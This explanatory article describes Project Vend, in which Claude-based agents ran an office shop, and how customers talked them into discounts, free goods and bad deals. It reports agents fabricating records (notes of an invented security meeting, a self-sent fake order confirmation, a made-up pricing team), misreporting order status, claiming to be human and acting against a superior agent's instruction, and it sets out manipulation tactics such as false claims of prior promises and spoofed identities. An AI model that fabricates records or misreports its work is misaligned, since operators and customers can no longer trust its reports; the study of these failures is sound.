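# How Anthropic and Andon Labs tried to stop customers exploiting the AI shopkeeper in Project Vend

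## The shop, its first losses and the diagnosis

Project Vend is an experiment in which an AI model runs a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude large language models. Anthropic set it up in 2025 with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems for safety. The shopkeeper is an agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, and the two companies nicknamed it Claudius to tell it apart from ordinary uses of Claude. Its customers were almost all Anthropic employees. They soon found they could talk it into discounts, free goods and sales below cost, and the shop lost money in its first trial. From mid-2025 the two companies changed Claudius's tools, procedures, instructions and underlying model, and they placed a second agent over it as CEO.

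### How the shop worked

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 27, 2025) is the main account of the first trial, or phase one. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop alone for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius could search the web, send email, talk to customers on the workplace messaging service Slack and change prices on the checkout system. It could also keep notes, because the shop's full history would have overflowed its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time.

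Customers could take a snack from the fridge and pay at the iPad, but much of the trade came to be special orders. Anthropic staff explain the steps in a company video, which has a transcript in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*:

1. A customer messages Claudius on Slack and asks for, say, Swedish candy.
2. Claudius searches for the item, emails wholesalers about supply and cost, and quotes the customer a price.
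3. The customer agrees, and Claudius orders the candy.
4. The wholesaler ships it. Claudius asks Andon Labs for physical help, and Andon staff collect the candy and load it into the machine.
5. Claudius tells the customer that the order is ready. The customer picks it up and pays.

Payment came last in this sequence, so the shop had already spent its money by the time the customer collected the goods.

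Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it. Claudius also could not pay for anything itself, so every purchase went through a human. But it decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product, and how to answer customers. It could cut a price or promise a discount in a Slack message without asking anyone.

Anthropic published part of the phase one system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any conversation starts. It begins "You are the owner of a vending machine". The next line tells Claudius to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products" from wholesalers and adds, "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". Most of the other lines are practical. They give Claudius an opening balance and two addresses, limit it to about 10 products per slot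 and about 30 of each in storage, and explain that "the kind humans at Andon Labs" charge by the hour for physical work but answer questions for free. The last line is "Be concise when you communicate with others". The published lines don't set a minimum margin (price minus cost, divided by price), limit discounts, or cover customers who claim that the shop owes them a discount.

Part of the reason is that Andon Labs had planned for a different kind of shop. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, told the podcast Latent Space in 2026 that they built the first version in about three days. They reused most of the code of Vending-Bench, their test in which models run a simulated vending business, and replaced the simulated parts. They expected Claudius to watch sales figures and adjust a selection of snacks, and had not designed it to take orders. If someone asked for a product, they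 wanted Claudius to act like an entrepreneur and wait to see whether, say, five other people wanted the product too. In practice, Claudius got whatever people asked for. These special orders invited haggling because each one needed a new quote in a private conversation with a customer who had every reason to bargain, whereas a shelf price is the same for everyone.

### What customers got out of Claudius

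A concession is anything Claudius granted a customer that lowered what the shop earned. In phase one, concessions took four main forms.

The most expensive mistake was probably quoting prices below cost. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and orders followed for what Claudius came to call "specialty metal items". These could have sold at a high margin, but Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, and some were below cost. Customers could get such a price just by asking for a quote, without tricking Claudius. Anthropic traced the steepest fall in the shop's net value to a large purchase of metal cubes that Claudius then offered for less than it had paid. *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's *New Yorker* profile of Anthropic, reports that tungsten sales on a single day in April cut Claudius's net worth by 17%.

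Getting a discount on a set price took customers a little more effort. In Anthropic's video, one employee recalls persuading Claudius that he was the company's "preeminent legal influencer" and should have a discount code to share with his followers. Claudius created a code for 10% off. When somebody then mentioned the code while making an expensive purchase, Claudius rewarded the employee with a free tungsten cube. Other employees began to claim that they were influencers too, or found other reasons to ask for a coupon. From memory, the employee thinks the shop went into the red after this. According to Lewis-Kraus, employees also made up their own codes and Claudius honored them, including one for 100% off.

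Anthropic reported that Claudius also let many people lower the prices it had quoted them because of discounts it had given elsewhere, so one customer's discount could lead to discounts for others. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, says a member of his team got $200 out of Claudius by falsely claiming that it had already committed to a discount. CBS News does not date the incident but reports that such scams were common in the shop's early days.

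Finally, Claudius gave some items away for free, from a bag of chips to a costly tungsten cube.

Apart from the metal cubes, it is hard to rank these by damage because Anthropic published a chart of net value over time but did not break down the losses by cause. The shop could still have done badly if Claudius had refused every discount, because some of its trouble had nothing to do with pressure from customers. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a staff fridge that had it for free, even after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when a citrus fruit went from $2.50 to $2.95.

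One episode is more informative about Claudius's concessions than any of the individual losses. Claudius had been offering Anthropic employees 25% off. An employee asked whether this made sense when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". At that share, the discount is nearly a price cut for everyone, lowering the average price by 24.75%. Claudius replied "You make an excellent point!" and, after some more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Claudius could follow the argument against the discount and turn it into a policy, but the policy had little effect on how it responded to the next customer who asked. When an operator corrects an agent like this in conversation, its agreement is probably not a reliable sign that the problem is fixed.

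### What a concession costs

Refunds and store credits also became important concessions in phase two. A refund returns money the customer has already paid, and a store credit is a balance the customer can spend later in place of money. Both look milder than a giveaway, but whether they are depends on details that are easy to miss in a chat.

In a hypothetical example, the shop buys an item for $10 and prices it at $20, a margin of 50%.

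| Outcome | Customer's cash the shop keeps | Cost of goods | Profit or loss | Shortfall against one full-price sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-price sale | $20 | $10 | $10 profit | none |
| 25% discount | $15 | $10 | $5 profit | $5 |
| Giveaway | $0 | $10 | $10 loss | $20 |
| Full refund, customer keeps the item | $0 | $10 | $10 loss | $20 |
| $20 store credit, customer keeps the item and later spends the credit on another one | $20 | $20 | $0 | $10 |

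The 25% discount takes a quarter off the price but half of the profit. A full refund with the goods kept is a giveaway under another name. (If the customer returns the item in a condition to be sold again, the shop loses only its $10 profit.)

The loss from store credit depends on whether and how the customer spends it. No money leaves the account when Claudius grants the credit, so the cash balance shows no loss that day. If the customer never spends the credit, the shop loses nothing. If they spend it on a second item they would otherwise have skipped, the shop loses the $10 it paid for that item. If they would have bought the second item anyway, the credit replaces a $20 sale, and the shop ends up $20 worse off than with two ordinary sales, the same as if it had refunded the money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on phase two, takes the harsher view and treats both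 refunds and store credits as revenue entirely forgone.

Concessions also compound, because a discount causes a loss whenever its percentage is larger than the margin. At a 50% margin, the shop still makes a profit after a 25% discount. But suppose Claudius had quoted $12 for an item that cost $10 because it never looked up the cost properly. The margin would be about 17%, and a 25% discount would bring the price to $9, a dollar below cost. Quoting too low makes any later discount more likely to cause a loss, which is a good reason for an operator to fix quoting first.

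### Anthropic's explanation and proposed remedies

Anthropic concluded in June 2025 that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but it thought there were clear ways to improve on most of Claudius's failures.

The first was Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which Anthropic speculated had left Claudius "far too willing to immediately accede to user requests". Petersson gave Latent Space much the same account, saying that a helpful assistant says yes when somebody asks for a free item.

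This explanation fits the discounts and giveaways well, but Claudius did refuse some requests. It turned down requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances, and Lewis-Kraus reports that it declined to stock methamphetamine and medieval weapons. Training may have given the model reasons to refuse dangerous requests but no comparable reason to refuse unprofitable ones. Helpfulness also doesn't explain the Irn-Bru offer well, since accepting it would have both pleased the customer and made a profit, and Claudius didn't accept. Anthropic did not try a differently trained model in the same shop, so the role of training remains a plausible guess.

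The second part was thin scaffolding, meaning the tools, prompts and procedures around a model. Anthropic thought it very likely that many of the mistakes came from a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. Willison, an outside reader, wrote in *Project Vend*, a blog post on the June report, that when he read the setup he immediately thought about gullibility and whether the staff could be trusted not to trick the machine.

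The third was weak memory. Anthropic called learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this first version. Poor memory would help explain why Claudius brought back the discount codes and why a customer could profit by inventing an earlier promise. It can't fully explain these failures, since a shopkeeper with no memory of a promise could also have declined to honor it.

To address these causes in the near term, Anthropic suggested stronger prompting, "structured reflection" by Claudius on how the business was doing, better search tools, and customer relationship management (CRM) software to track dealings with customers. It also expected general progress in models, including their handling of long contexts, to help. For the longer term, it raised the possibility of training a model specifically for business, perhaps by reinforcement learning, which would reward the model for sound business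 decisions and discourage selling heavy metals at a loss.

By December the two companies had tried most of the near-term list. They gave Claudius a CRM system and better search, rewrote its instructions, required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting, and moved it to newer models. They did not adopt structured reflection under that name, but the CEO agent came closest to it by setting targets and making Claudius report on them. They never trained a model to keep shop, so the remedy aimed most directly at the first suspected cause went untried. Anthropic also said it had added no new guardrails or classifiers (programs that screen messages) against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its rules. Phase two is therefore evidence of how far an operator can get by changing the setup around a general-purpose model and upgrading to a newer one, which is about all most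 operators could do.

### Timeline

Anthropic notes that there is no completely clean line between the phases, because work on the setup continued throughout.

- Spring 2025: Sonnet 3.7 runs the shop alone for about a month. From March 31 to April 1 Claudius claims to be a human being in a blue blazer, then returns to normal.
- June 27, 2025: Anthropic publishes its account of phase one. Andon Labs has already begun to improve the scaffolding.
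- August 28, 2025: Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) appears, with examples of safety incidents and misbehavior from the company's deployments of AI agents.
- Second half of 2025: phase two proceeds with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, new tools and new agents. The shop expands to New York and London.
- December 18, 2025: Anthropic publishes its account of phase two and reports better business results, along with several ways in which staff could still manipulate the agents.
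- June 2, 2026: Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports for *Fortune* that the project has grown into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

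## Quoting prices that cover the cost

In phase one, when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius tended to reply immediately with a low price and what Anthropic later called "an over-optimistic delivery time". The customer could accept right away, and the shop then had to either honor a price that might not cover its cost or back out of the sale.

Claudius could have used web search to check costs before quoting prices. Anthropic reported that when somebody asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two suppliers this way. But nothing in the setup forced it to look up the cost before it answered, and it hadn't done so for the metal cubes.

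### From request to quote

For phase two, Anthropic prompted Claudius to double-check the price and the delivery time with its research tools whenever a request for a new product came in. Anthropic did not publish the wording of this prompt, but its description implies roughly the following sequence:

1. A customer asks on Slack for something the shop doesn't stock.
2. Claudius looks up the product on suppliers' websites and compares what they charge.
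3. It checks how long delivery would take.
4. It works out a price that leaves a profit, and sends the customer that price and a delivery time.
5. If the customer accepts, Claudius asks a human to make the purchase.

The most important step is for Claudius to do the research before it quotes a price, because looking up the cost afterwards is too late to prevent a loss. Delivery time also affects profit, since a customer whose order arrives weeks late has a fair case for a refund or store credit.

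### The tools behind the quotes

The simplest new tool was an updated inventory system that always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. In phase one, Claudius had relied on its own notes for these figures. Now it could check a proposed price for a tungsten cube in stock by comparing that price with the purchase cost.

This doesn't help with products the shop has never bought. For those, Anthropic gave Claudius a web browser to check prices and delivery terms on suppliers' sites, and let it do deeper research to find and compare suppliers.

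Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay, so that it would always check with a human before buying. The person approving a purchase might notice that the shop was about to pay $80 for something it had promised for $50. However, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders said that they looked at big purchases but were lenient, and they gave a $6,000 titanium cube as the sort of thing they would refuse. Claudius therefore had to get ordinary prices right by itself. The check also did not prevent underpricing of goods already in the fridge, because the shop had paid for them before anyone haggled over them.

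Andon Labs made another change to improve customer service, and it may also have helped with quoting. In *Reality*, their 2026 interview with Latent Space, the founders explain that a single agent with ten Slack conversations open had to keep jumping between different orders and research. The second version ran several branches of the same agent, each with the context for its own conversation and some shared memory. An agent that works on one request at a time is probably less likely to lose track of what the requested product costs.

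### What the change achieved

Prices tended to go up and waits got longer, and Anthropic judged the new quotes more realistic. It said forcing Claudius to follow procedures was "among the most impactful changes we made", though the research tools had also helped a lot. "We rediscovered that bureaucracy matters", it wrote, comparing procedures and checklists to an institutional memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes.

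The comparison fits Claudius, which agreed to drop discount codes in phase one and quickly went back to them. An agent can follow a standing instruction to check the cost without remembering last month's losses or having learned the right lesson from them.

Anthropic published no separate figures for this change, such as how many quotes fell below cost before and after it, or the average margin on special orders. The shop's overall results improved, but Anthropic was also changing the model and the other tools at the time. Its judgement that this was the key change therefore rests on what its staff saw. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* also calls the research-first procedure the key change, but it draws on Anthropic's report and adds no new evidence. Another operator could count below-cost quotes fairly easily by logging the cost beside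 each quote.

Some evidence also suggests that prompting did not fix the problem everywhere. In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs listed "overly optimistic pricing estimates" as a common mistake among its agents. The report covers seven machines in several companies' offices and six models, so it can't show how well Claudius in particular was quoting that summer. By 2026 the founders thought that Claudius, now on a newer model, had become better at not quoting too low.

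Higher prices can also drive customers away. CBS News quotes an Anthropic employee asking, "Why on earth did I just spend $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish?", which works out to about $57 a pound. CBS News gives neither the date nor what the shop paid, so the price may have reflected expensive shipping on a small order, or the candy may have been overpriced. A shop can avoid quoting below cost by charging too much, but an operator who counts only losses would miss the customers who stopped asking for quotes.

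### How much room a discount needs

Seymour Cash, the CEO agent whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions, put a number on what a quote should earn: "No pricing under 50% margin." The lowest price that meets a target margin is

price = cost / (1 − margin).

At a 50% margin the price has to be at least twice the cost. If the shop then takes a discount off that price, the new margin is

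1 − (1 − old margin) / (1 − discount).

For a hypothetical item that costs the shop $12, a 25% discount works out like this:

| Margin before the discount | Price | Price after 25% off | Profit or loss | Margin after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $24.00 | $18.00 | $6.00 profit | 33% |
| 33% | $18.00 | $13.50 | $1.50 profit | 11% |
| 20% | $15.00 | $11.25 | $0.75 loss | −7% |

At Seymour's minimum the shop can grant the discount and still keep a third of what the customer pays. The 33% case is included because an agent that confuses margin with markup, and so adds 50% to the cost, ends up with that margin.

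Under the rule, the shop can make about two such mistakes before it sells at a loss. A second 25% discount would lower the price of the $24 item to $13.50, and a third would lower it to about $10.13, which is less than the shop paid.

All of this depends on knowing the full cost. Suppose the $12 leaves out $3 of shipping. The $24 price then has a margin of 37.5% instead of 50%, and after a 25% discount the profit is $3 instead of $6. The $15 price earns nothing even without a discount. A supplier's website also won't list Andon Labs' hourly fee for physical work, which was part of the phase one setup.

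### Margins by product

Anthropic published a chart of the 15 best-selling products across all the machines, with the profit margin on each. By The Decoder's reading, T-shirts and stress balls had margins above 40%, while hats with the shop's own brand name, "Vendings and Stuff", sold at a loss of about 50%. If that loss is a percentage of the sale price, as margins usually are, a hat that cost the shop $15 sold for $10.

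Anthropic says it is "not entirely sure why" the hats were so cheap. The shop may have meant them as advertising, but that is only a guess. The hats were among the 15 best sellers, so the agents had many chances to notice the loss, which makes it harder to excuse than a bad quote for a one-off order. Anthropic joked that a cynic might question expanding a business that couldn't yet reliably profit from even its most popular items.

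Tungsten cubes caused the shop's steepest loss in phase one. Clothius, the agent that designed and sold custom merchandise, later made a profit on them, but only on some types. This became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. Some of the improvement in margins therefore came from lower costs, not from better quoting.

The chart is also a poor test of the quoting procedure because it covers only the best sellers. Claudius most needed the procedure for unusual special orders, and most of those would never sell enough to appear on the chart.

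### What a sound quote can't prevent

Anthropic said that Claudius got much better at "good-faith business interactions". The words "good-faith" matter because research before quoting protects the shop from Claudius's own carelessness, but much less from a customer who waits for an honest quote and then starts to bargain.

Knowing what an item costs doesn't help Claudius decide whether it really promised a customer a discount. Claudius might research an item properly and quote $24, and the customer might reply that Claudius promised him 25% off last week. The employee who got $200 out of Claudius used a false claim of this kind, which better research into suppliers would not have exposed.

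Longer conversations make this harder. Axel Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius was usually good at resisting tricks that took only one or two messages, but always came to believe a story that somebody built up over ten or more. By then the cost check is far back in the conversation. A procedure that covered this case would have to make the agent check the cost when it first quoted a price and again every time the price changed.

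The procedure also doesn't fit some deals, such as sales of store credit, which has no supplier price to look up. Andon Labs describes an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 that held a "Happy Hour" and offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. At a 50% margin, that credit buys goods that cost the shop $25, so the shop would lose $24 on each sale once the customer spent the credit. Another customer asked for a thousand of these deals, and the agent agreed to give him $50,000 in credit for $1,000.

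The agents also proposed a bad contract for onions, despite good research on the price. A product engineer asked Claudius to fix a price for a large order in advance. Seymour Cash reported bulk prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65, or $260. The customer would buy the onions himself in January, and the two sides would settle any difference from the contract price. If onions then cost $0.80, the shop would owe him $60, and if they cost $0.50, he would owe the shop $60. This was a bet on the price of onions, with no margin for the shop. The agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

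Staff also tried to profit by buying gold bars below the market price. Even the improved inventory system could mislead the shopkeeper here, because it shows what the shop paid for an item. If the shop had bought a bar for $4,000 and the market price had since risen to $4,400, a sale at $4,200 would look like a $200 profit, but the customer could resell the bar and make another $200. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these attempts succeeded.

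A speaker in Anthropic's company video, transcribed by Learning Library, says the team had misjudged "how bad the agents were at spotting what was weird". He adds that agents are easier to keep on track when they can recognize that something is outside their normal work. This suggests giving the agent a rule for quoting on requests that are not simple purchases, such as sending them to a human.

Finally, a prompt can't guarantee that the model does the research. Andon Labs found that its agents sometimes gave customers false information because they forgot to use a tool to check it. Whatever the model, an operator can check more reliably by looking at the log of tool calls than by asking the agent. When one of the founders asked an agent who made sure that its prices were fair, it described a pricing and finance team that reviewed every price change, and then made up names for four members.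 That agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, not Claude.

A firmer approach is to not let the language model decide prices. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for the suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench*, which simulates a year of online retail. They argue that suppliers played by a prompted model, as in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, are "vulnerable to manipulation". In their simulation, fixed code sets every price and concession and decides whether to accept an offer, and a language model only puts the decision into words. They mainly wanted reproducible results, so they did not test whether a shop earns more this way.

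In a shop like Claudius's, the equivalent would be a checkout that calculates a minimum price from the recorded cost and rejects anything lower, whatever the agent has told the customer. That could have stopped the sale of hats at a loss and any discount that took an item below cost. It would not have stopped the onion contract, which involved no sale by the shop, and it would work only if the recorded cost was right.

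## Keeping customer records, taking payment first and dividing the work

An honest quote doesn't protect the shop from false claims about earlier promises, like the one that got an employee $200 in the CBS News story. For phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius a CRM system to track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Claudius also got a way to take payment before ordering, and the two companies split its work among several agents.

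### A record of past orders

An agent like Claudius needs written records more than a human shopkeeper does, because it loses a conversation with a customer once newer text pushes it out of the context window. Claudius could take notes in phase one, but it had to decide at the time what was worth writing down. A CRM has a set place for each customer and order, so Claudius can look up a name weeks later and see what that person bought.

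Andon Labs found that its agents sometimes gave customers false information about special orders because the correct facts no longer fit in the context window. Axel Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent would say an order was on its way when it hadn't contacted the supplier.

Neither company has described how Claudius used the CRM in a dispute. With an ordinary CRM, checking a customer's claim would go roughly like this:

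1. A customer asks for $200 off and says that Claudius agreed to it last week.
2. Claudius looks up the customer and reads the past orders, quotes and promises.
3. If it finds the promise, it gives the discount on the terms it recorded.
4. If it finds nothing, it charges the full price or asks a human to look through the Slack messages.

The last step works only if Claudius records every real promise. Otherwise a missing entry could mean that the customer is lying or that Claudius failed to record the promise, and an agent that tends to accommodate customers will probably assume the latter. An operator can avoid this with a rule that no discount counts unless it is in the CRM.

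It is also safer for the checkout or the supplier's system to enter payments and orders automatically, because an agent that can put false entries in its own files may later read them as facts. During the blue blazer episode in phase one, Claudius's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened, according to Anthropic. On another occasion, when Andon staff asked an agent for proof that it had placed an order, it sent itself an email that looked like an order confirmation and forwarded it to them.

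Customers can influence the record too. During the Happy Hour that Andon Labs described, a customer asked the agent to begin its replies with scores out of 10 for the customer's trust and business, and it did. The man who negotiated $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 scored 10 on both. Andon Labs thought the agent gave far more weight to these scores than to profit.

A CRM should identify customers by the unique ID of their Slack account, because someone else can copy their name. Andon Labs' Slack integration originally showed agents only a user's name. Some people made a profile identical to an Andon employee's and convinced an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, though nobody ordered any because a human checked purchases.

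Many concessions don't depend on a false claim about the past. One customer said he was very poor and had lost his food stamps, and got a free bag of chips. In phase one, customers also bargained by pointing to discounts that Claudius really had given other people, which a CRM would have confirmed.

Anthropic marks the introduction of the CRM on its chart of the shop's performance, alongside the opening of new machines. In the caption, it says that changes to the setup in general "seem to have stabilized and, eventually, improved" the business. Anthropic doesn't say whether the CRM affected discounts, giveaways or false claims, and it doesn't mention the CRM when it discusses which changes worked. The CRM could well have helped, but no published evidence shows that it reduced concessions.

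Andon Labs also gave its agents a memory of the person they were chatting with. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that this was meant to make the agents "really wholesome and fun to interact with". That purpose differs from checking customers' claims, and an agent that remembers a customer fondly might be easier to talk into a discount.

### Payment before purchase

In phase one, an employee suggested that Claudius rely on pre-orders for specialized items, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. But in the order process that Anthropic staff described, customers still paid at pickup, so a pre-order was only a promise to buy.

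Phase two added a tool for creating payment links, which let customers pay a set amount online. Claudius could now collect payment up front, and Anthropic says this reduced its risk of "being bilked by unscrupulous customers". The links probably also made Claudius less likely to tell customers to pay into an account it had invented, since the tool supplied the payment details.

Suppose a customer wants a tungsten cube with her team's logo. The cube costs the shop $60, and Claudius quotes $120. If she pays at pickup, Claudius orders the cube as soon as she agrees, and the shop doesn't recover its $60 until she collects it. If she pays by link, Claudius sends the link with the quote and orders the cube only after the $120 arrives.

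| What goes wrong | Payment at pickup | Payment before the order |
|---|---|---|
| She withdraws before Claudius orders | Nobody loses anything | Nobody loses anything, as the shop returns any payment |
| She withdraws after Claudius orders | The shop is out $60 and has a cube that few other people want | She loses the $120, unless the shop gives a refund |
| She asks for a lower price at pickup | The shop has to agree or keep the cube | The shop already has the full price |
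| The supplier takes the money and never delivers | The shop is out $60 | She is out $120 until the shop gives a refund, and the shop is then out $60 |

Haggling at pickup may be the more important problem. By then, the shop has already spent $60 on the cube. If nobody else wants a cube with that logo and the customer offers $20, the shop loses $40 by accepting and $60 by refusing. Even a tougher shopkeeper than Claudius would be tempted to accept. Prepayment removes the customer's leverage, even if Claudius gets no better at saying no.

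Paying first puts more risk on the customer. If Claudius falsely tells her that the cube is on its way, she has paid for an order that doesn't exist. She also has to wait for her money if something goes wrong, because Andon Labs handled refunds manually.

Prepayment does not prevent underpricing. If a customer talks Claudius down to $20 and pays immediately, the shop still loses $40. During the Happy Hour, the agent was paid up front for credit, but selling $50 of credit for $1 was still a bad deal.

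In the big credit sale, the customer didn't even pay the $1,000, because the agent let him cover it with the credit he was buying. After subtracting another $13 for orders, the agent told him he had $48,987 left. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000, but the agent later described the $1,000 as a "major cash injection". Prepayment protects a shop only if the agent has to wait for real money to arrive, and a payment company's confirmation is better evidence of payment than the agent's own arithmetic.

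Anthropic says that Claudius could collect payment first, but not how often it did. It gives no figures for abandoned orders before or after the change. To get the full benefit, an operator should probably build the rule into the purchasing tool, so that the agent can't submit a special order until the payment has cleared.

Claudius also got two smaller tools, one for setting itself reminders, which would be useful for following up on late deliveries, and one for creating and reading Google feedback forms. A form might have helped with the founders' original plan for Claudius to stock a requested product only if several people wanted it, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claudius used one that way.

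### One shopkeeper in ten conversations

In phase one, a single agent might have to jump between ten Slack threads at once. Backlund told Latent Space that this made the service very bad.

A single agent can also carry a mistaken belief from one conversation into another. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that this happened during the blue blazer episode. Claudius started to believe it was human in an exchange with Backlund, and the idea "trickled into" its conversations with customers, who had no part in it. It told one of them that it would be at the vending machine at 11:30 a.m. A false belief about a discount could presumably spread the same way.

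In phase two, each thread had its own branch of Claudius. The branches shared some memory, so customers still felt they were talking to one shopkeeper. Using separate branches also kept each context shorter, which may have helped because Andon Labs' founders had seen in Vending-Bench that very full context windows made models break down.

If the branches share too little memory, a customer who is refused a discount in one thread can open another and try again, or claim that Claudius agreed in the first. But a false story that a customer plants in one thread can reach every branch if they share too much. Sharing the CRM's orders, payments and approved discounts, but not the conversations themselves, would be a reasonable compromise. The founders haven't said exactly what the branches shared.

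Separate branches also can't protect Claudius from a customer who gradually persuades it in a single thread. They might even make this more likely, since a branch that handles only one thread has little information beyond what that customer says.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, went further, saying that to run a profitable vending business he would give the agent small, separate tasks, each with only the information it required. Backlund agreed that this would get an operator "pretty far", but not all the way, because the real world is messy. Customers' orders for onions and gold bars support his view.

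### A separate agent for merchandise

Custom merchandise was among the most common requests, so Andon Labs added an agent called Clothius to handle it. According to The Decoder's description of Anthropic's diagram, Clothius and Claudius both worked under the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, which communicated with them and with the human staff through Slack.

Clothius had its own tools for designing products to a customer's specifications. It could put an image on an object and order the finished item. It mostly made T-shirts and hats, with some socks and other items, but its most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding. Anthropic says many of these products made a decent profit.

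In-house laser etching helped make some types of tungsten cube profitable. Prepayment matters most for custom goods like these, because a shop can put an unwanted bag of candy back on the shelf but will struggle to resell a cube with somebody else's logo on it.

Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. This seems plausible to me.

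Clothius could take a T-shirt from sketch to order without needing Claudius's agreement, whereas Seymour Cash's job was to rule on the deals Claudius was negotiating. A speaker in Anthropic's video, transcribed by Learning Library, says that using Claude as both CEO and store manager "was just too similar".

Clothius's profits may have other explanations. It had better design tools than Claudius ever had, customers can't easily compare the price of a custom product with prices elsewhere, and the etching machine lowered costs. Anthropic didn't try giving the design tools to Claudius alone, so nobody knows how much the second agent added. Having a specialist didn't guarantee sensible prices either, since Clothius's range included the own-brand hats, which sold very cheaply.

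A second agent could give customers another way to cheat. Someone could tell Clothius that Claudius had promised a free hat, and Clothius would have no memory of that conversation to check. Anthropic reports no such case, but an operator with several agents should have them all use the same record of discounts.

Andon Labs still divides work among agents, but in a different way. Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) reports that the company's later shops have a lead agent, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. In principle, this could separate the agent that customers flatter from the one that spends the money. But Backlund told Latent Space that he and Petersson had explored the choice of setup "too little", and he offered no general rule for when to add another agent.

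At Anthropic, the agents had by then divided the work in a new way themselves. Seymour Cash handled new projects, such as a mystery box it wanted to sell, and Claudius handled daily requests. Both could also buy things from Amazon themselves, which led to a mix-up. Seymour told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until it had finished, so its cheerful report of the purchase appeared right below Seymour's order not to make it. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its instructions. Software engineers usually prevent this kind of collision with a lock, which here would let only one agent at a time check out a given order.

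## Putting a CEO agent over the shopkeeper

Claudius now had better research, customer records and payment links, but nobody had the job of saying no. So during phase two, Anthropic and Andon Labs added a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same Claude model. It became CEO of the shop after a disputed staff election.

### Seymour's instructions and powers

Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius "wasn't really prioritizing financials", so he and Backlund added a CEO agent to keep track of it. They prompted the CEO "super hard to be super capitalistic" and to put profit first at all times. Anthropic says the CEO was meant to put more pressure on Claudius to perform, and in particular to stop it from discounting indiscriminately and giving too much away. Neither company has published the prompt.

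Claudius kept dealing with customers, while Seymour looked after the long-term health of the business. Seymour had a tool for setting "objectives and key results", a management method that ties each goal to a number. For instance, Seymour could tell Claudius to sell 100 items in a week or to make no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in the Slack channel where the two agents discussed strategy.

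Anthropic published one of Seymour's messages to Claudius. Seymour praises Claudius for $408.75 in revenue, 208% of the target, then gives the "Q3 Mission" of $15,000 in revenue for the quarter, of which the shop had made $2,649.20. Seymour also sets two rules: "All financial decisions require CEO approval. No pricing under 50% margin." The message asks Claudius to watch the tungsten quotes for "urgent service recovery" and ends with "Execute with discipline. Build the empire."

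Seymour miscalculated the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when $15,000 minus $2,649.20 is $12,350.80. The $63.55 error was harmless in a motivational message, but Seymour also made decisions about margins and refunds, where a similar error could turn a profit into a loss. An operator would do better to have ordinary software calculate the figures and give them to the CEO agent.

Seymour's target was ambitious. By late August 2025, all of Andon Labs' vending machines had made a little over $14,000 in total sales, and the target for this one business was more than that in a single quarter.

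The wording of the rules probably mattered more. If an item sells at exactly a 50% margin, any discount breaks the pricing rule, but a full refund doesn't, because a refund isn't a price. A store credit doesn't break it either, and it doesn't reduce the revenue already counted towards the target. Only the approval rule covered refunds and credits, so limiting them depended on how strict Seymour was when Claudius asked.

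Anthropic doesn't say whether software enforced the approval rule or Claudius was just told to follow it. Claudius seems to have followed it. Andon Labs' August 2025 safety report describes a deployment, almost certainly the one at Anthropic, in which two agents ran daily operations under a CEO agent. After months, Andon Labs had not seen an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep a CEO decision, but the decisions themselves were a problem.

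### The published results

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, but the number of refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient financial treatment for customers, but it approved such requests about eight times as often as it denied them.

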